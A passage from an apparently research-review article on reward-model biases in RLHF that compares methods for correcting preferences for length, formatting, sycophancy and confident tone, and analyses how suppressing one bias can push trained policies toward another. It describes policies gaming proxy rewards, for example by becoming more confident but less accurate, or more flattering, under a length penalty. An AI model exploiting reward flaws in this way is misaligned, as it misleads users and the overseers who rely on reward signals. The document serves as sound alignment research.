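These are large reductions, and the test responses came from a different rewriting model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. But training and test covered the same 12 bias types, so the results don't show that the models resist other types. The scalar baselines also used a different loss, which may account for part of the gap. JudgeBench accuracy fell by about three to four points in all three comparisons. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a policy either.

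### When the correction goes too far

Miscalibration for structure and sycophancy increased because the response with the feature loses in every pair that Bharadwaj and colleagues constructed. Training on these pairs only pushes the reward model's bonus for the feature down, even after the bonus reaches zero.

Fine-tuning on the constructed pairs makes the models choose responses with the targeted feature less often. That is useful for jargon, which the models chose far more often than people did. But people and the models both chose the structured response 89.5% of the time. Fine-tuning lowered the models' rate to about 80%, and miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. For sycophancy, the models already chose the agreeable response slightly less often than people did. Fine-tuning widened that gap, and miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

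Bharadwaj and colleagues give the same explanation. The evidence is weak, since the 95% confidence intervals for both increases include zero. Those intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the before and after results as separate samples even though both used the same test pairs. The increase for structure deserves more weight than the one for sycophancy, because the human judgements of sycophancy were less reliable.

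There is reason for similar caution about Zhou and colleagues' results. With constructed pairs added, the scalar Llama model was right on 77.2% of the original test pairs and 83.7% of the biased ones. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well on both. The model's higher accuracy on the biased pairs suggests that it now penalises the cues, which mostly favour the worse response in this benchmark. The rewriting may also have made the worse responses easier to recognise. The bias sensitivity rate can't detect such a penalty because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong.

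The amount of constructed data also matters. For the generative judge, one constructed pair for every four ordinary ones gave the lowest bias sensitivity rate, 10.8%. With equal numbers of each, the rate was 11.9% and RewardBench accuracy fell to 75.2%.

A developer can reduce the risk by first comparing the reward model's preferences with people's and correcting only the features on which they differ. Another option is to put the feature in the chosen response as often as in the rejected one, so that the opposing training updates cancel when the reward model gives the feature no bonus. But if people have good reasons to like a feature, such as structure, its bonus should not be zero.

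### Changing length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, construct one set of pairs to correct length and another to teach content. They start from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response, A, is clearly longer than the other, B. GPT-4o-mini then writes two kinds of variant:

- Versions with the same meaning but a different length, made by adding or removing filler, repetition and wordy phrasing.
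- Versions with the same length but different content, made by removing details or substituting information.

OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, scores the original pair and then variants in which one response's length has been changed. If its preference reverses for more than half of the variants, the researchers conclude that length had decided the original preference. This happened in 47% of pairs. For those pairs, they train the reward model to prefer B to the version of A that is as short as B. They also train it to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content. This gave 412,286 training pairs in total.

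The original data marked A as better, but the new pair marks B as better than a shorter text with A's content. This reversed label is wrong if A was preferred for its content, so the method depends on OpenLLaMA judging content correctly once the lengths match.

The table compares the reward models and the policies that Kim and colleagues trained against them with PPO. The third column covers pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter response. The win rates are against Llama 2 7B.

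| Reward model | RewardBench | Accuracy when the shorter response was preferred | Policy's plain win rate | Policy's length-corrected win rate | Policy's average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 48.6% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Corrected | 50.6% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the method removes length bias without harming general performance. The claim about length bias is well supported, since the uncorrected model picked the longer response three times out of four when it was the wrong choice. But a coin toss would score 50% in the first two columns, so although the corrected model no longer favours length, it doesn't recognise quality on these tests either.

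The policy results are better than that would suggest. Answers became 45% shorter while the plain win rate rose by four points. Brevity alone can't explain the higher win rate, because the ODIN policy wrote answers of similar length and did far worse. Perhaps the pairs with damaged content taught the reward model to notice faults that are common in a small policy's answers but rare in the benchmarks. The experiment doesn't test whether the method prevents answers from growing, because the policy trained against the uncorrected reward model didn't write longer answers than it had before training.

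### Finding the features before building the pairs

All the rewriting methods described so far need a list of features. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the list. The language model reads two responses that the target reward model has scored and suggests short descriptions of what might have earned the higher score, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity".

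Another model tests each suggestion by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Suggestions that pass become the preferred examples for training the explainer with DPO. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the best trained explainer's suggestions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. Score changes of any size count, so about a quarter of suggestions would pass if the edits moved scores at random.

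To look for biases, He and colleagues run the explainer on 50 preference pairs. They keep a suggestion only if it passes both tests and comes from a pair where the reward model disagrees with the human label. For RM-Mistral, this produced six features, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. GPT-4o then writes each feature into rejected responses from Skywork, and a second GPT-4o call checks the result. This left 811 pairs for FsfairX, 775 for RM-Mistral and 528 for a small Skywork V2 model.

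Each reward model was fine-tuned on an equal mix of its constructed pairs and ordinary ones, and a control copy was fine-tuned on the same total number of ordinary pairs. RewardHackBench tests resistance to tricks such as flattery, broken reasoning and off-topic answers. The JudgeBiasBench figures are scores, and higher is better.

| Reward model | Test | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With constructed pairs |
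| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 1.7B | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The control is the most useful part of the study because it shows that ordinary pairs alone account for 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. The constructed pairs add two or three points for the two older models and almost nothing for Skywork. Bharadwaj et al. have no such control, so some of their improvement may also come from extra fine-tuning. On JudgeBench, all three models stayed within two points of their starting scores. He et al. didn't train a policy.

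The search is also only partly open-ended, because the prompt for the explainer's first round of training lists unnecessary length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and several of the discovered features closely resemble these. With only 50 pairs, the search can easily miss rare features. If a reward model agrees with people on 75% of the pairs, only 12 or 13 remain in which to find a bias.

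RRM doesn't need a list of features, but it covers only those that don't depend on the prompt. A reward model trained with it could still favor long answers to coding questions and short ones in chat.

### Checking the constructed pairs

A rewrite can change more than the feature being tested. In one example from He and colleagues, the question "Why can cattle fly?" gets a confused answer in which cattle have wings. The rewriting model added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the answer to test whether the reward model favors directness. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit had also corrected the answer, so the rise is weak evidence that the reward model favors directness. Two language models nevertheless gave this method's edits average scores above 9 out of 10 for changing only the intended feature.

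If a rewrite accidentally changes more than the intended feature, the training pair's label is still right as long as the rejected response stays worse, though the pair teaches less about the feature. But the change can also improve the rejected response. Adding a list, for example, may make a muddled answer easier to follow. If the rejected response becomes better than the chosen one, the pair teaches the wrong preference.

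The studies differ widely in how strictly they check their constructed pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure has no step to confirm that the chosen response is still better. Kim and colleagues use a small classifier to check whether the meaning stayed the same or changed as intended, and it removed less than 1% of about 945,000 variants. The study by He and colleagues keeps a pair only if the chosen response is still better and only the rewritten response has the feature. If it made 500 attempts for each of RM-Mistral's six features, about three quarters failed this check or a length limit, leaving 775 pairs. The high pass rate in Kim and colleagues' study may therefore be due more to a lenient classifier than to clean rewriting.

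Even a strict check has the biases of the model that performs it. In both Zhou et al. and He et al., GPT-4o writes the pairs and also verifies them. If a confident tone leads GPT-4o to prefer the wrong answer, it discards the pair, even though training on such pairs would help correct a biased reward model.

The rewriting model can also introduce an imbalance. In the constructed pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote every rejected response but none of the chosen ones. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalising phrases that GPT-4o uses often, without reducing its bonus for jargon. None of these studies measures this effect, so the risk is only inferred from how the pairs are made. It can't explain the gains on JudgeBiasBench for tone and formatting, because there the same model rewrote both responses. RRM avoids the problem by reusing existing text. For the other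 methods, a simple precaution would be to have the same model rewrite the chosen response too, without adding the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their test pairs but not for their training pairs.

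## Whether a corrected reward stays corrected under training

A developer can also correct the reward model's score instead of changing the preference pairs. Researchers usually test such a correction by checking that the score no longer favours a feature, such as length, on a fixed set of responses. But a policy in training writes its own responses, and a correction that works on the test set can fail on those.

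### Four corrections to the score

ODIN, the reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, learns to put its preference for long responses into the length output, which the developer then discards. Zhang and colleagues adapted this design to bold text and lists. Their model produces a quality score, r_A, and a format score, r_D, and the sum of the two has to predict the labels:

preference loss = −log σ([r_A + r_D](chosen) − [r_A + r_D](rejected))

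A second loss compares both scores with a count of bold words or list items across a batch of responses:

correlation loss = |correlation(r_A, count)| − correlation(r_D, count)

Training lowers this loss by making the quality score, r_A, unrelated to the count and the format score, r_D, closely related to it. If the labels favour lists, r_D can account for that preference, so r_A doesn't have to.

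In the comparison with deletion, this model preferred bold text only 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0%, against 89.0% and 92.5% without correction. The paper's text names r_D as the reward used in this evaluation, but this is probably a mistake for r_A. Training pushes r_D to rise with the number of bold words and list items, so a model scored by r_D should strongly prefer both, while r_A should give results near 50%.

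When a pattern is rare, its correlation with reward in a batch may be based on only one or two examples, which makes it mostly noise. Bold text, for example, appears in fewer than 2% of responses, so many batches contain almost none. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the correlation loss in batches without it. The table shows the effect of correcting only for bold text. Both corrected rows use the same weight on the correlation loss, and the last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench.

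| Correction | Preference for bold | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.0% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two outputs, ordinary batches | 56.0% | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two outputs, grouped batches | 54.5% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |

Both versions removed most of the bias, but only the grouped one kept the reward model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues then used a corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, which is a less demanding test than training a policy against it.

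The second kind of correction uses a fitted curve. FiMi-RM, described under length bias, builds the curve into the reward model's training, and the two networks take turns, switching every eight steps. A simpler version works on a finished reward model. Post-hoc calibration, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2025, estimates the typical score at each length from responses of similar length and subtracts it:

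corrected score = score − typical score at that length

The third correction is the linear probe, with which Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from a reward model's activations. If h is the list of activations at the last word of a response, just before the layer that computes the score, and p is the length direction, scaled to length 1, the correction is:

new h = h − (p · h) p

In most scalar reward models, the final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the activations h, with weights w. Removing the direction p from h then lowers the reward by (p · h) × (w · p), where p · h is the response's position along p and w · p is how much the reward rises per unit along p. If w · p is 0.5 and a padded solution lies 2 units further along p than a concise one, the correction lowers the padded solution's score by 1 point relative to the concise one's.

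Fein and colleagues made a similar probe for hedging, using pairs such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and "The answer is". All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing the probe's direction reduced this bias in every model. The method worked poorly for sycophancy and for the preference for particular models' writing styles, perhaps because these are more closely tied to quality and to other features.

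The simplest correction is the length penalty discussed earlier, with λ setting its size:

corrected reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

With λ at 4, an extra 100 tokens cost 4 points, whether they contain padding or a useful explanation.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one feature can push the policy towards others that correlate with it. They call this reward bias substitution.

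Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, confident tone and real quality, but users care only about quality. If the three features are normally distributed among the starting policy's answers and β is 1, the optimal policy raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with all three, counting its correlation with itself as 1.

Hedging takes extra words, so suppose length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, and confidence is unrelated to quality. Average confidence then rises by 0.5 standard deviations (1 − 0.5). If the developer removes length from the reward, average confidence rises by 1 standard deviation instead. The reward for confidence is unchanged, but the reward for length had been holding confidence down.

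If longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length also makes the policy's answers worse on average. The table shows four starting policies with the same reward model and correction. In each case, the correction shortens the average answer by one standard deviation.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
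| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The names in the last column come from Lamparth and colleagues, who also allow for a correction that changes neither quality nor any other spurious feature, and for substitution that leaves quality unchanged.

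Lamparth and colleagues cite a precedent from research on image classifiers, in which suppressing one misleading cue made the classifier rely more on the next.

### Why test pairs can't separate the outcomes

The four rows above are essentially the proof of Lamparth and colleagues' impossibility theorem. (In their version, length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, so confidence falls after the correction. They count a change in either direction as substitution, and the proof works with either sign.)

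A benchmark such as RewardBench uses the reward model to score existing responses. The responses and the reward model are the same in all four rows, and only the starting policy differs, which the benchmark doesn't use. Accuracy, win rates and the correlation between reward and length are therefore identical in the four cases, although the outcomes range from a clear improvement to a clear loss. Knowing the true quality of every test response wouldn't distinguish the cases either, since that is also the same in all four.

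A correction can also pass a test simply because the test reuses the data the correction was fitted to. If a developer measures how strongly the score depends on length in a set of responses and subtracts that dependence, a second measurement on the same set will find none.

The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. The examples use normal distributions and a simple sum of features only to make the calculations easy, and the result doesn't depend on real language models having these properties. It does depend on the test responses coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). The estimate is poor when training favours rare responses. If one answer in 10,000 has a trait that training will make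 common, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain no example of it.

Ranking tests also don't detect changes in the scale of the reward. If a correction shrinks every score difference by a fifth, the same response still scores higher in every test pair, but training with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 now has the same effect as training on the original scale with β = 0.125. The policy stays closer to its starting point, so it may show less of every bias. A developer could then credit the correction with an improvement that a stronger KL penalty would also have produced.

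In a second theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can identify the outcome by training one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then measuring how the two policies differ in true quality and in every other spurious feature. This is close to true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the same differences. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure. But it assumes a way to measure true quality and a complete list of spurious features, and developers usually have neither for open-ended questions.

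### A length penalty during GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by adding a length penalty to the GRPO runs described earlier, which trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback prompts against the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8, with four random seeds at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
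| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change, so the policy probably still had the knowledge but used it less reliably when it had to write the answer. The change in sycophancy was not statistically significant.

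Confidence and accuracy didn't change in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the harm, not reinforcement learning in general. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because confidence rose and accuracy fell. The policy lost more than a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA, while its stated confidence rose by only four percentage points.

The experiment doesn't show how the penalty caused these changes. The reward model may have pushed the policy towards confidence once long answers were penalized, as the theory predicts. This is plausible because the same reward model was one of the five that Fein and colleagues found to give hedged answers lower scores. But the policy might drop hedges just because this shortens its answers, even if hedging didn't affect the reward model's scores. It might also drop intermediate steps that helped it recall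 the answer. Repeating the runs with the preference for confidence removed from the reward model, perhaps using Fein and colleagues' probe, would help separate these explanations.

The size of the penalty matters too. Lamparth and colleagues chose λ in advance instead of matching it to the reward model's actual dependence on length. If a model adds 3 points per 100 tokens and the correction subtracts 8, the corrected reward falls by 5 points per 100 tokens, so it depends on length more than the original did. Fein and colleagues found that the reward model used in the experiment has little length bias within prompts and tends to give padded answers lower scores, so the penalty probably created a bias against length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do unexpected damage, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes a real bias toward long answers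 without overcorrecting.

Substitution also requires the features to be linked. Lamparth and colleagues looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The prompts were Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty could favour flattery. When the researchers asked separately for a simple verdict, the verdicts showed no reliable link with length. Sycophancy also didn't clearly increase in the GRPO runs, so a link between two features doesn't guarantee that training will exploit it.

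### Two published corrections under best-of-n

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested post-hoc calibration and the linear probe on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. They used each corrected model to pick answers by best-of-n. Three of the researchers had worked on the probe.

As mentioned under length bias, calibration almost eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval. Best-of-n depends on the correlation within prompts, which ended up negative for all four newer reward models and larger than before the correction for three of them. On GSM8K's maths problems, the correlation ended up positive for all five models and larger than before for the four newer ones.

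Differences between prompts can explain this. In the earlier example, every answer about shop opening hours scored 1 and every answer about sleep scored 3. If those answers average 20 and 220 tokens, a line fitted to the pool rises by 0.01 points per token. When one sleep answer is 100 tokens longer than another, subtracting the line lowers the longer one's score by one point more, so the corrected score penalises length where the original didn't. The reverse may have happened on GSM8K. If harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the fitted line slopes down, and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus.

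The effect on the chosen answers was mixed. With calibration, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model. Two of the losses were larger than chance would explain. The probe did better. It produced a net improvement for four of the five reward models, though it made results worse in at least one setting.

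These results show that a correction can pass its own test and still lead to worse choices. They don't show substitution, because the re-test didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or other features in the chosen answers. Overcorrection could equally explain the two clear losses.

Other research suggests that benchmark scores poorly predict how well a reward model works in training. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), where the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

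### What 30 published methods reported

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, looking for evidence that a method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. None of the 30 met their criterion, which required a paper to state which features were considered spurious and report how true quality and each of those features changed in the policy.

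| Evidence about the policy | Works |
| --- | --- |
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work didn't report the other spurious features as required | 12 |
| No measurement of the change in quality | 13 |

Post-hoc calibration and the probe are among the five in the first row because of the re-test. None of the 30 works measured the policy's confidence, which a length correction is likely to affect.

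This finding shows only that evidence is missing. Some of the 12 works in the second row may be complete successes, and most of the researchers couldn't have known about the criterion because it came later. Lamparth and colleagues accept several kinds of measurement as evidence of quality, including length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. Those win rates rely on a language model as judge, so a bias shared by the judge and the reward model could make a policy look better than it is.

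### How far this applies to balanced data

Balancing changes the training pairs rather than the score, but in a simple case it has the same effect as adjusting the score directly. As explained earlier, randomly removing pairs in which the response with a feature was preferred lowers the reward model's bonus for that feature by a fixed amount, regardless of the responses' content.

If a developer balanced the invented list example this way, a reward model that fits its labels perfectly would score every response with a list 0.64 points lower than before and leave all other score differences unchanged. Subtracting 0.64 from the score of every response with a list would have the same effect, so in this case balancing the data is the kind of correction that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, and their theory applies. If the policy's answers with lists also tend to be the thorough ones, training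 on the new reward will make thorough answers less common than training on the old one would.

This equivalence is calculated for an ideal reward model. A real one learns from limited data and may change how it scores other features when the pairs change. For example, if a model was using length as a substitute for thoroughness, it might learn to recognise thoroughness directly once length stops predicting the labels, or it might start relying on confident tone. The calculation also fits length less well than lists, because whether a response is the longer one depends on the other response in the pair.

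The argument about test pairs applies no matter how a developer produced the reward model, because the model's scores on existing responses don't depend on the policy that will train against it. An even split in the training data and a 50% result on matched pairs are therefore not enough to show that a policy will behave well.

Balancing may push policies towards other biases, but this is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed the length-balancing experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. They consider the results consistent with overcorrection, but can't rule out harmful substitution because neither study measured any other spurious feature in the policy.

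Zhang and colleagues report a case in which one bias grew while others shrank. Another team had created OffsetBias by fine-tuning the reward model FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. The table shows how often each model preferred a response with a given pattern to the same response without it.

| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Opening such as "Sure" |
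| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

The preference for bold text weakened, but the preference for lists rose by 15.5 points, which is too much to be chance with 200 pairs. This is the closest evidence here that correcting the data can strengthen an untargeted bias. However, the result is for the reward model, not a policy. There was also no control model fine-tuned on ordinary pairs, so any further training might have had the same effect.

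RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, should be less open to this problem because it corrects for all prompt-independent features at once. Lamparth and colleagues point out that RRM's theoretical guarantee relies on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that a borrowed response always loses.

Some developers train a policy directly on balanced pairs with DPO, which has no separate score to correct. Lamparth and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO by treating the score implied by the policy's probabilities as the reward. Their result about measuring the trained policy still holds in full. For DPO, the impossibility theorem applies only to corrections that change this implied reward one feature at a time, which balancing the pairs may not do.

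### The recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

- Use the corrected reward in best-of-n or a short PPO or GRPO run, and report the change in true quality.
- Measure the other spurious features in the resulting answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
- Report the scale of the reward before and after the correction.
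- Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and check that the correction doesn't depend on differences in average score between prompts.

When quality falls without substitution, they suggest also testing a partial correction. If half the correction improves quality but the full correction reduces it, the correction is too strong and the developer can scale it back. If every amount reduces quality, the feature probably carries real information about quality, and a weaker correction won't solve the problem.

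These checks take much more compute than a benchmark. Testing two starting policies, each with and without the correction on four seeds, would need 16 training runs. Best-of-n takes less compute, but it optimizes less strongly against the reward model than training does, so a correction that works under best-of-n may not work under GRPO. Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment used only one starting policy.

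Measuring more features also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent features has a 5% chance of appearing to change when it hasn't, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%, and with ten features it is 40%. Lamparth and colleagues don't correct for this, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

The checks compare averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. A policy that became more confident on medical questions and less confident on history questions could have the same average confidence as before. Measuring each kind of prompt separately would help but would need more data.

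The checks can also rule out substitution only among the features the developer measures, and the choice of quality test matters just as much. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who tracked only length, sycophancy and MMLU would have found shorter answers and no sign of harm.
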